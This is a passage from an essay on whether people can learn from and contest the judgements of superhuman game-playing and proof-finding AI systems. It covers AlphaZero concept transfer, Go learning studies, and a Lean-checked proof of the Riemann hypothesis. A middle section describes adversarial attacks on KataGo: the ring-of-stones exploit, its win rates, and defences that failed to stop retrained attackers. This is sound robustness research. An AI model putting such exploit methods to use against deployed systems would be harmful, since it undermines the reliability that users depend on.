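An ending can have a human window even when the play looks incomprehensible. Queen against rook looked incomprehensible to the masters in Toronto, but the French endgame expert André Chéron had set out a winning method in seven pages. Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, was 14 and staying at Friedel's house when he said that he could of course win the same ending, but he then failed against the computer. He worked out a strategy in bed that night and beat the table's defence without a mistake the next morning. So this ending has a human window, although the table itself lies outside it. No one has found a comparable method for the longest six- and seven-piece wins or proved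 that none exists.

Van Emden and Vellino retell one of Michie's examples from outside chess. The Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control in the 1970s and kept the human operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, and were tempted to interfere when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when it went wrong. Michie concluded that people cannot supervise a program written for performance alone. He returned to this danger in a 1983 report for the European Community, *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, written with the chess master and computer scientist Danny Kopec.

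Van Emden and Vellino are optimistic about the middle of Michie's scale. They argue that when memory and calculation both cost money, the cheapest program for a demanding task will balance the two, as programs built on human-like concepts do. They suggest that an engine of grandmaster strength working inside the window could give a grandmaster reasons to change his mind about a move. Today's engines do balance memory and calculation, with millions of stored network weights and a fast search, but they don't offer such reasons. A program can be in the middle of the scale without using any concept that a player would recognise.

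### Rules and commentary drawn from the machine's play

Researchers have tried to make endgame tables understandable to people by compressing them. Van Emden and Vellino describe one method, which the computer scientist Ross Quinlan worked on. It collects all the positions in which the table recommends the same move, looks for features they share, and replaces the list with a rule that tests for those features. The resulting rules take up far less memory than the table. But the features a program selects can separate the positions correctly and still mean nothing to a player. Other researchers trained neural networks to tell wins from draws in the ending of king and pawn against king, but the networks, like the tables, are unreadable to people.

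Searching the tables for a concept that people already have is easier. *6 man Chess and Zugzwangs* reports a complete search of the six-piece tables for positions in which having to move is a disadvantage, which found new types. The same paper describes extracting helpful guidelines from the tables as a challenge, even though six-piece chess was essentially solved. The most usable advice has come from human experts such as the grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote three books on endings after studying the tables. Players have also used the tables to correct their own rules. In 1851 two leading analysts described a position in which a lone knight could hold out against two bishops, and players believed them until the tables showed that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves.

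Stockfish supplies only evaluations and moves, and even labels such as "blunder" come from the websites that display its output. Language models are now being used to put an engine's play into words. For years, researchers built systems that commented on moves chosen by others. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a model that chooses a move itself and then explains it.

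Fluent commentary can be badly proportioned or false. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about every move in a game, whether routine development or a critical sacrifice. A model connected more closely to an engine's internal signals did better, giving routine moves a clause and writing a paragraph where features such as king safety changed suddenly.

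*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) deals with false commentary by splitting it into single claims and checking as many as possible with an engine and a record of where the pieces stand. Players can then contest part of a commentary in the same way as a line of play. A player can check "The knight attacks the rook" on the board herself, but "White has lasting pressure" is harder to settle, and an engine can only repeat its evaluation.

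*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) uses a test closer to Michie's. Its system selects the important branches of an engine's strategy and describes them in words, and the test is how well a player can then follow the strategy. A description that sounded wise but left the player unsure how to answer the opponent's replies would fail.

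## Whether people can be taught the missing reasons

A player who cannot say why an engine prefers one quiet position to another may lack a concept that the engine has. Perhaps she could learn it, as Leko learned to win with queen against rook. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this idea with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They distinguish knowledge shared by people and the machine, knowledge only people have, and knowledge only the machine has. An earlier, longer version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), concludes that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans lack but can grasp.

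In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. It is harder to establish whether it also has concepts that people lack, because a program can be superhuman simply by calculating more, and nobody can teach that. Schut and colleagues look only for knowledge, including new ways of combining familiar ideas.

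### How to find a concept inside AlphaZero

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

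The search supplies the evidence for choosing the weights. It produces the line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates clearly lower. The researchers assume that some concept accounts for the preference, so they look for weights that give the preferred line at least as high a total as the rejected line at every step. (If the plan is to avoid something, they reverse the condition.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 4, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 3 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 satisfy the condition, because they give the preferred line a total of 4 and the rejected line a total of 1. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 fail, because the totals are 2 and 3. Each further pair of positions adds a condition. Among the weights that satisfy every condition, the method picks those that are smallest overall, which tends to leave most weights at zero.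 One of the layers the team used has 16,384 activations.

The team looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by using positions from its own games where the finished program and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. Many of the resulting directions still represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the team applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is then tested on others. A copy trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

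The second filter tests for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the activation patterns that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

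The same comparison is the main evidence that AlphaZero encodes chess knowledge that people lack. In one late layer, the network's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmasters' games. So AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from the human games. But a pattern need not be useful, and grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

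### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, without being told which concept a position illustrated. The team asked them to spend two hours choosing moves, one hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's main lines, and two hours on new positions for the same concepts. Each phase had four positions per concept. The players also wrote down their thoughts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasoning for it.

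Schut and colleagues report the results without saying which player was which:

| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, since a net gain of 11 positions from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests, and the team presents the study as a proof of concept.

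A bigger problem is that the human study had no comparison group. In the network experiment, comparison with a copy trained on random positions showed that the concept's own examples made the difference. No grandmaster spent the hour on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only that the answers in this study tend to be strange and started looking for strange moves. The team acknowledges this possibility but thinks it is less likely because grandmasters already search for unobvious ideas. The positions used before and after study may also have differed in difficulty, although the team assigned them at random.

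The scores could also understate what the players knew. The team did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, so a player could lose a point for an equally good move. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They had found the idea but misjudged its worth, and Wu thinks that judgement is the part nobody can put into words.

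It is also unclear whether the players could have said what they had learned. In a position illustrating one concept, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour makes sense several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost otherwise. The grandmaster, who had chosen e3, understood the point after seeing the lines and called the move clever.

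A doubter can contest that reason by putting the pawn back on its original square and checking whether the sacrifice still works, but the reason explains only one move. Another example of the same concept involves pushing a pawn in front of White's own king to gain space, and the team concedes that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. The team's method produces no written description of a concept, and the descriptions in the paper are the researchers' own attempts. The player who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four, without a statement of the general idea that anyone could dispute.

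### What Go professionals learned from their programs

The evidence from Go covers far more people, though nobody controlled what they studied. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

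Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs, the first new move of a game was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse, so professionals lost much less by experimenting.

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendation improved too. Players had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar boards. The study doesn't establish how the programs brought this about,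 or whether the novelty caused the improvement.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), examined whether players need to see more than the moves themselves. It compared Korean professionals' play before AlphaGo beat Lee, after that match, and after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. AlphaGo had shown the public only its moves. Leela Zero was free, and players could run it themselves to see the moves it was considering, its estimate of the chances after each one, and the continuation it expected. Play hardly improved between the match and Leela Zero's release. It improved clearly after the release, but only in each player's first 50 moves of a game.

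Military service provided a comparison group, because Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months. Professionals who were serving had little access to the programs, and their play stayed roughly level. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" rather than from its actions alone. But win rates and sample lines don't explain quiet positions, just as they didn't explain move 37. Players could also enter any position into Leela Zero and get an immediate answer, thousands of times over, so their improvement may have come from practice and feedback, as Wu would expect. Conscripts also got less ordinary practice, since they could play in at most one tournament a month.

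In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out that professional Go matches ban the use of programs, so better moves in those matches must reflect learning. Before the programs were available, a professional's average move left a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the best move would have. This gap then shrank by about 30 per cent. Players made fewer serious errors, and the younger and less skilled ones improved most.

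A second study by the same group, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found a less welcome effect, which was that players converged on a few standard sequences for opening a corner of the board. The sequence that became most popular had hardly ever appeared before 2017, but soon made up 18.7 per cent of all corner openings. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from about 8–13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent. The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8 per cent of the openings of the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth.

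Choi and colleagues suggest that the programs don't explain why a sequence is better, so only top players understand enough to make use of it. That may be right, but they did not test anyone's understanding. The same figures would appear if top players simply studied with the programs more and trusted them more. Professionals might converge like this whether they had learned reasons or only which sequences the program rates highly.

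### Michie's criterion and new words

Michie proposed a stricter test for machine learning in 1988. A program meets his weak criterion if it predicts better as it sees more data, and his strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read. To meet the "ultra-strong" criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the same data without the program's help. The grandmaster study doesn't show that AlphaZero's lessons meet that last requirement, because no one studied the positions without AlphaZero's lines.

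Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, did make the comparison, using a program that learns rules written in logic. Participants could not work out a relational concept (one that links several things, as "grandparent" links three people) from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. Giving people a definition is much closer to teaching a reason, since they can read it, try it on a case and find that it gives the wrong answer. But the concept was far simpler than a judgement about a whole Go board.

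Machine-made rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. The rules helped when they were, roughly, short enough to learn and easier to apply than the method people would otherwise use. People given rules that did not meet these conditions played worse than people who had taught themselves. Michie's human window therefore has limits that researchers can measure, and a correct account of a superhuman move could easily fall outside them.

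In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people understood a program less well when it used invented concepts with meaningless labels. Schut and colleagues avoided labels by teaching with examples alone, but they note that a truly new concept may need a new term, because existing words lead people back to existing ideas.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people and machines should share new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. As a demonstration, they gave a language model new words that set the length of its answers or made them more varied. In later work, Hewitt and others asked models to describe such words in English. Some descriptions relied on words that had the same effect on the model but seemed, to people, unrelated to that effect. These trials show that a new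 word can control a model, but not that a person has understood the word.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a person has learned a concept from a model. The model would teach the concept through examples and quizzes, and the person would then predict whether it applies to new positions. If people could pass this test, players could use the concept in an argument, because one could claim that a position lacks the feature and the other could check. Passing still wouldn't show that the feature is good to have. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI, expresses only a hope that models which justify their actions in English may speed up human learning.

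### Playing the right move and rejecting a wrong one

People may learn to play the right move without being able to challenge a wrong one. The chess and Go studies measure only the first ability, because they all grade people against a program. Such grading would give full marks to someone who copied the program perfectly, mistakes included, and would usually mark down someone who avoided one of those mistakes.

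Training might weaken the second ability. A professional in 2016 had formed her judgement without the program, so her surprise at a move was independent, though perhaps not strong, evidence that something was wrong. After years of study with a program, her sense of a good position comes partly from the program. She plays better, but her agreement with its next verdict is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

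One grandmaster in the AlphaZero study objected to a pawn advance that AlphaZero played in a drawn ending, which forced the draw at once. The player said that other safe moves would have given a human opponent the chance to go wrong. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to Thompson's table. But the player already knew how people behave under pressure and didn't need a new concept to object, so the episode doesn't show that teaching helps.

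An experiment on the second ability would need positions in which the program is wrong and the researchers can prove it. Chess endings with seven pieces or fewer would do, because endgame tables give the true result. The program only has to be better than the participants, so they could be strong club players and it could be an engine with a restricted search, which would still make some mistakes. The researchers would collect the engine's moves that threw away a win or a draw, and pair each with a correct move that looked equally surprising. Real mistakes are better than planted ones, which people might spot for reasons that don't apply to a program's own errors.

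The researchers would then divide the players at random into three groups. The first would study examples of a concept with the engine's lines, the second would spend the same time on unrelated positions from the same engine, and the third would not study. Afterwards everyone would choose moves in new positions, as the grandmasters did. They would also accept or reject moves that the engine recommends, each shown with its supporting line. Anyone who rejected a move would have to give the reply that refutes it.

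The second task has to measure both the share of wrong moves and the share of right moves that a player rejects. A player who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong moves and 20 per cent of the right ones can tell them apart to some extent, while one who rejects 60 per cent of both shows only a general suspicion. To detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of wrong moves rejected, each group would need to judge about 100 wrong moves, or somewhat more because one player's answers tend to be alike. A dozen players per group, each judging 12 wrong moves, would be a reasonable start.

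In a final task, the researchers would change one detail on which a move depends, such as the pawn on h6, and ask players whether the move is still good. A player who has learned the reason should change her answer, while one who has learned only what such moves look like will probably recommend it again. In quiet middlegame positions, the researchers could check answers only against a much stronger engine, so those results would be less reliable. If the first group chose better moves than the second but did no better at rejecting wrong ones, the lessons would have taught players the engine's verdicts without giving them the means to contest them.

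## When a human objection to a superhuman judge is worth heeding

A superhuman engine plays so few wrong moves that a player who can partly tell them from its right ones may still be mistaken nearly every time she objects. The engine is right more often than she is, so contesting its verdicts seems pointless. Philosophers make a similar case for deferring to human experts.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 verdicts and 100 of them are wrong. A human checker flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. She raises 90 sound objections and 990 false alarms, so about 8 per cent of her objections are sound. If she flags only 0.1 per cent of the right verdicts and still flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones, she raises about 10 false alarms, and about 90 per cent of her objections are sound.

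The same calculation works for any error rate *e*:

odds that an objection is sound = e / (1 − e) × (share of wrong verdicts flagged) / (share of right verdicts flagged).

With one error in 100 verdicts, an objection is more likely to be correct than mistaken only if the checker is more than 99 times as likely to flag a wrong verdict as a right one. Catching more errors helps much less than raising fewer false alarms. If she flagged every wrong verdict and 10 per cent of the right ones, only 9 per cent of her objections would be correct. If she flagged just a fifth of the wrong verdicts but only 0.1 per cent of the right ones, two thirds of her objections would be correct. Her objections also become less reliable as the system improves. At one error in 1,000, even a checker who flags 90 per cent of wrong verdicts and only 0.1 per cent of right ones would be mistaken in slightly more than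 half of her objections.

People should still take objections into account. A verdict with an 8 per cent chance of being wrong is eight times as likely to be wrong as an average one. If a second look costs £100 and an uncaught error costs £10,000, looking again after each objection saves a net £700 or so on average, provided that the second look would find the error. Overturning the verdict because of the objection alone would require a much higher chance that the verdict is wrong.

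A checker can reach those odds by objecting only when she has evidence that others can test. Lander and Parkin ran almost no risk of a false alarm when they contradicted Euler, because anyone could check that their four fifth powers added up to another fifth power. A checker who objects because a move feels wrong doesn't have this protection, since others can't test her feeling.

### A ring of stones that KataGo rated as safe

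Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict its replies. With about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker learned to win more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The attacker was not a strong player, and a novice on the team beat it.

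In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Suppose the ring has five liberties and no way to gain more, while each of the attacker's groups around and inside it has at least eight. If the players take turns filling each other's liberties, the ring runs out first.

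A person can count this, but KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are rare in normal play. A test by Wang and colleagues supports this. In a position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change altered the true score by at most a point and did not affect which groups would survive, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

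Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In one game the ring could no longer be saved by move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237. Anyone who said during those 48 moves that the ring was lost would have been right, regardless of the program's track record.

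Playing on settles a dispute about the ring, because the person wins by capturing the stones that the program rated as safe, but it could not show a doubter whether AlphaGo's move 37 was good. Having KataGo search for longer would have been less useful than playing on. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. In five positions where KataGo could still have won, even a billion visits did not lead it to the right move.

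A machine discovered the flaw, though. Go players had been studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. People could easily recognise the flaw once it was found, and AI critics that look for errors on people's behalf are built in the hope that people will be able to recognise those errors too.

### What the 2024 defences repaired

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of defending a Go program. KataGo's developers had already begun the first in December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The resulting versions held up well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker using a larger and more oblong ring won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. In another new attack, which did not involve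 rings, a slightly older version of KataGo needlessly let its opponent take two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found. The final version usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

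The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, in case the old type relied too much on local patterns to judge a large ring. The new program played at roughly the level of top professionals but still lost 78 per cent of its games against a ring attack.

These defences stopped most of the attacks that the programs had trained against and made new ones harder to find, but the programs still lacked what a beginner can learn from a short explanation. The new rings differed mainly in their size and in the stones inside them, and people found them all about equally easy to handle. Someone who understands why a surrounded group dies when it runs out of liberties can apply that to a ring of any shape.

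Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, says in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz that a person who tries the ring attack on today's KataGo will fail. He adds that many other patterns probably mislead the program, and that most of them would be harder for people to understand. His first claim is about the best-known attacks, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each defence.

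### A fortress in chess

Chess players call a position a fortress when the weaker side can keep the stronger side out forever. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published one that chess programs misjudged as a win for Black. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop three, Black's extra material is worth 29 pawns.

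The position is a draw, and a person can prove it in a few sentences. Black's three bishops move only on dark squares, and White's king and pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them. Black's other pieces cannot move, because they and White's pawns block one another, and the pawn on c6 guards the only empty square next to Black's king. White ignores two chances to capture a rook and moves the king back and forth between the light squares e2 and d1. After fifty moves by each side, White can claim a draw.

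Most chess verdicts involve too many lines for a person to prove, but this argument covers every line at once, because no move can put a dark-squared bishop on a light square. The proof holds whatever score an engine gives. An engine that counts pieces and looks a few dozen moves ahead will still have Black 29 pawns ahead at the end of every line, while one that searches further or treats the fifty-move rule differently may report something close to zero.

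Many claims about fortresses are weaker than this. If a player objects only that a position looks impossible to break into, the engine may find a sacrifice that breaks through, which would make her objection a false alarm.

### Shin Jinseo's handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out his two-stone handicap. Shin placed both stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point in compensation. Morse values this advantage at about 18 points.

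The other conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking. Morse believes the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He thought KataGo's strange third move meant it would try to trick him, so he played too cautiously and then too aggressively. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, mostly by protecting his lead and simplifying the position.

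He had good reason to avoid fights. 羊城晚报 explains that when a program starts a fight, or leaves an unsettled group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Players who reason this way are applying the base-rate argument, and they are usually right. The argument would mislead them against a trapped ring, which KataGo leaves undefended only because it has misjudged the danger.

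Shin's wins did not refute any of KataGo's verdicts. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he began the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent chance of winning. He lost seven points of that lead but still won by 11.5, so the result agreed with the evaluation. The match is evidence of how far the best human is behind KataGo. By that measure Shin did extremely well, since Morse says that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90 per cent of casual games against professionals with the same handicap. To refute a verdict, Shin would have to show that the move or evaluation KataGo gave in a particular position was wrong.

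Morse recalls that in commentaries on his own championship games, Shin called some of KataGo's recommended moves errors and named the moves he considered correct. The weight of such an objection depends on its subject. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo throughout the match, but that KataGo is far better at judging which of two promising positions is worth more. Wu has a similar view of where Go programs are weakest. If Shin says that a recommended move loses a group, other players can follow his sequence to the capture. But KataGo is more likely to be right when he merely prefers a different quiet move.

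### When the experts' own answers were wrong

Experts can also be mistaken when they have done a full calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The team had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

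Most of the initial objections to Astra were therefore mistaken, although they came from specialists. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many of the experts' solutions were wrong, but suppose it was four. In that case, Astra disagreed with the experts on five problems, and the experts were right about one. GLM 5.3, a weaker model, got 29 of the 50 problems wrong. Checked against the same uncorrected solutions, it would have faced at most 33 objections, 29 of them correct. So the same experts, making the same four mistakes, would be right in 20 per cent of their objections to Astra and at least 88 per cent of their objections to GLM.

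The objections to Astra were still worth heeding, because they led the experts to correct their solutions. When two answers differed, at least one had to be wrong, and the experts found out which by checking their work. Agreement gave them no reason to check, so a mistake that an expert and Astra both made could have gone unnoticed, and some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

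Some objections require little or no knowledge of physics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, but in one of its failures it took the starting data from a published paper instead of the question, which specified different data. A person could find that mistake by comparing the two sets of data. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve, and a single correct solution is enough to refute a verdict like that.

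### What "superhuman" implies about one verdict

A record of 99 right verdicts in 100 is an average over many kinds of case. Suppose 99 per cent of cases are ordinary and the system gets 99.9 per cent of them right. The remaining 1 per cent have some unusual feature, like the ring, and it gets only 10 per cent of those right. Its overall record is still 99 per cent. If a checker flags 90 per cent of wrong verdicts and 10 per cent of right ones, her objection has less than a 1 per cent chance of being sound in an ordinary case, but a nearly 99 per cent chance in an unusual one.

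If a system is superhuman, that is a reason to trust its verdict over one's own when nothing more is known about the case. A Go player with no argument for either of two quiet moves should choose the one KataGo rates higher. But the system may be a worse judge than she is of some kinds of position, and its errors there can be large and easy to see. KataGo lost large groups that a beginner could have saved. Once other people have counted the liberties and confirmed that a ring of stones is lost, the program's record is no longer a reason to doubt them.

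It is harder to know in advance that a case is unusual. Almost anyone who disagrees with a superhuman system can find something special about the case, and if that justified an objection, most objections would again be false alarms. The objector needs separate evidence that the special feature matters, such as earlier cases with the same feature that the system got wrong. Before Wang and colleagues published their games, a player who distrusted KataGo's evaluation of a ring of stones had no such evidence and would have had to count the liberties herself.

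## Machine-found proofs that can be checked but not read

A system that proves a theorem can supply evidence that other programs can check, while a player who distrusts a Go program has to find the evidence against it herself. Machine checking had its hardest test so far in mathematics after 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this might be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Nobody could explain either at first, but several programs had confirmed the proof within about a day, whereas nobody could establish that move 37 was the best move.

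### A proof released only as code

The zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859, takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many less obvious points. Riemann thought it very likely that the less obvious zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, a claim now called the Riemann hypothesis. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and if the zero's real part is β, the wave's height grows roughly like x^β. For primes up to a trillion, that height is on the scale of a million if β is 0.5, but 250 million if β is 0.7. If the hypothesis is true, the primes deviate from their expected density about as little as possible.

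Alpöge published 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The files prove five theorems. One extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Reading the code at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day would take about 16 years. Alpöge published no paper with them. He had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. The real length is 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

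Alpöge put months of expert work into the proof with Claude, according to a news report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts this with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge still had not mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he published it.

### Buzzard's four questions

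Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such a proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He was writing about OpenAI's October papers, of which he counts 722. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, and three of those without it have since failed because of a sign error. He advises asking whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, answered all four questions for Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

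Formal statements are easy to get wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version in Lean for all natural numbers, then points out that Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An expert would notice this in a two-line statement, but one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not contain. In about 38 of OpenAI's results, the accompanying code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

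The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the statement excludes that point.

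Compiling means having Lean work through every file and build the finished proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

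Code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove, for instance if it redefines a term. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the statement in this file.

The remaining risk was that the proof passed only because of a bug in the checking program. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export is inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with these runs.

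Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks on the day of the release, including the ones that went wrong. Two checkers in the current Lean package stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof. A different checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them after he raised the limit. None of the failures he logged was a rejection.

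### Why several programs checked the proof

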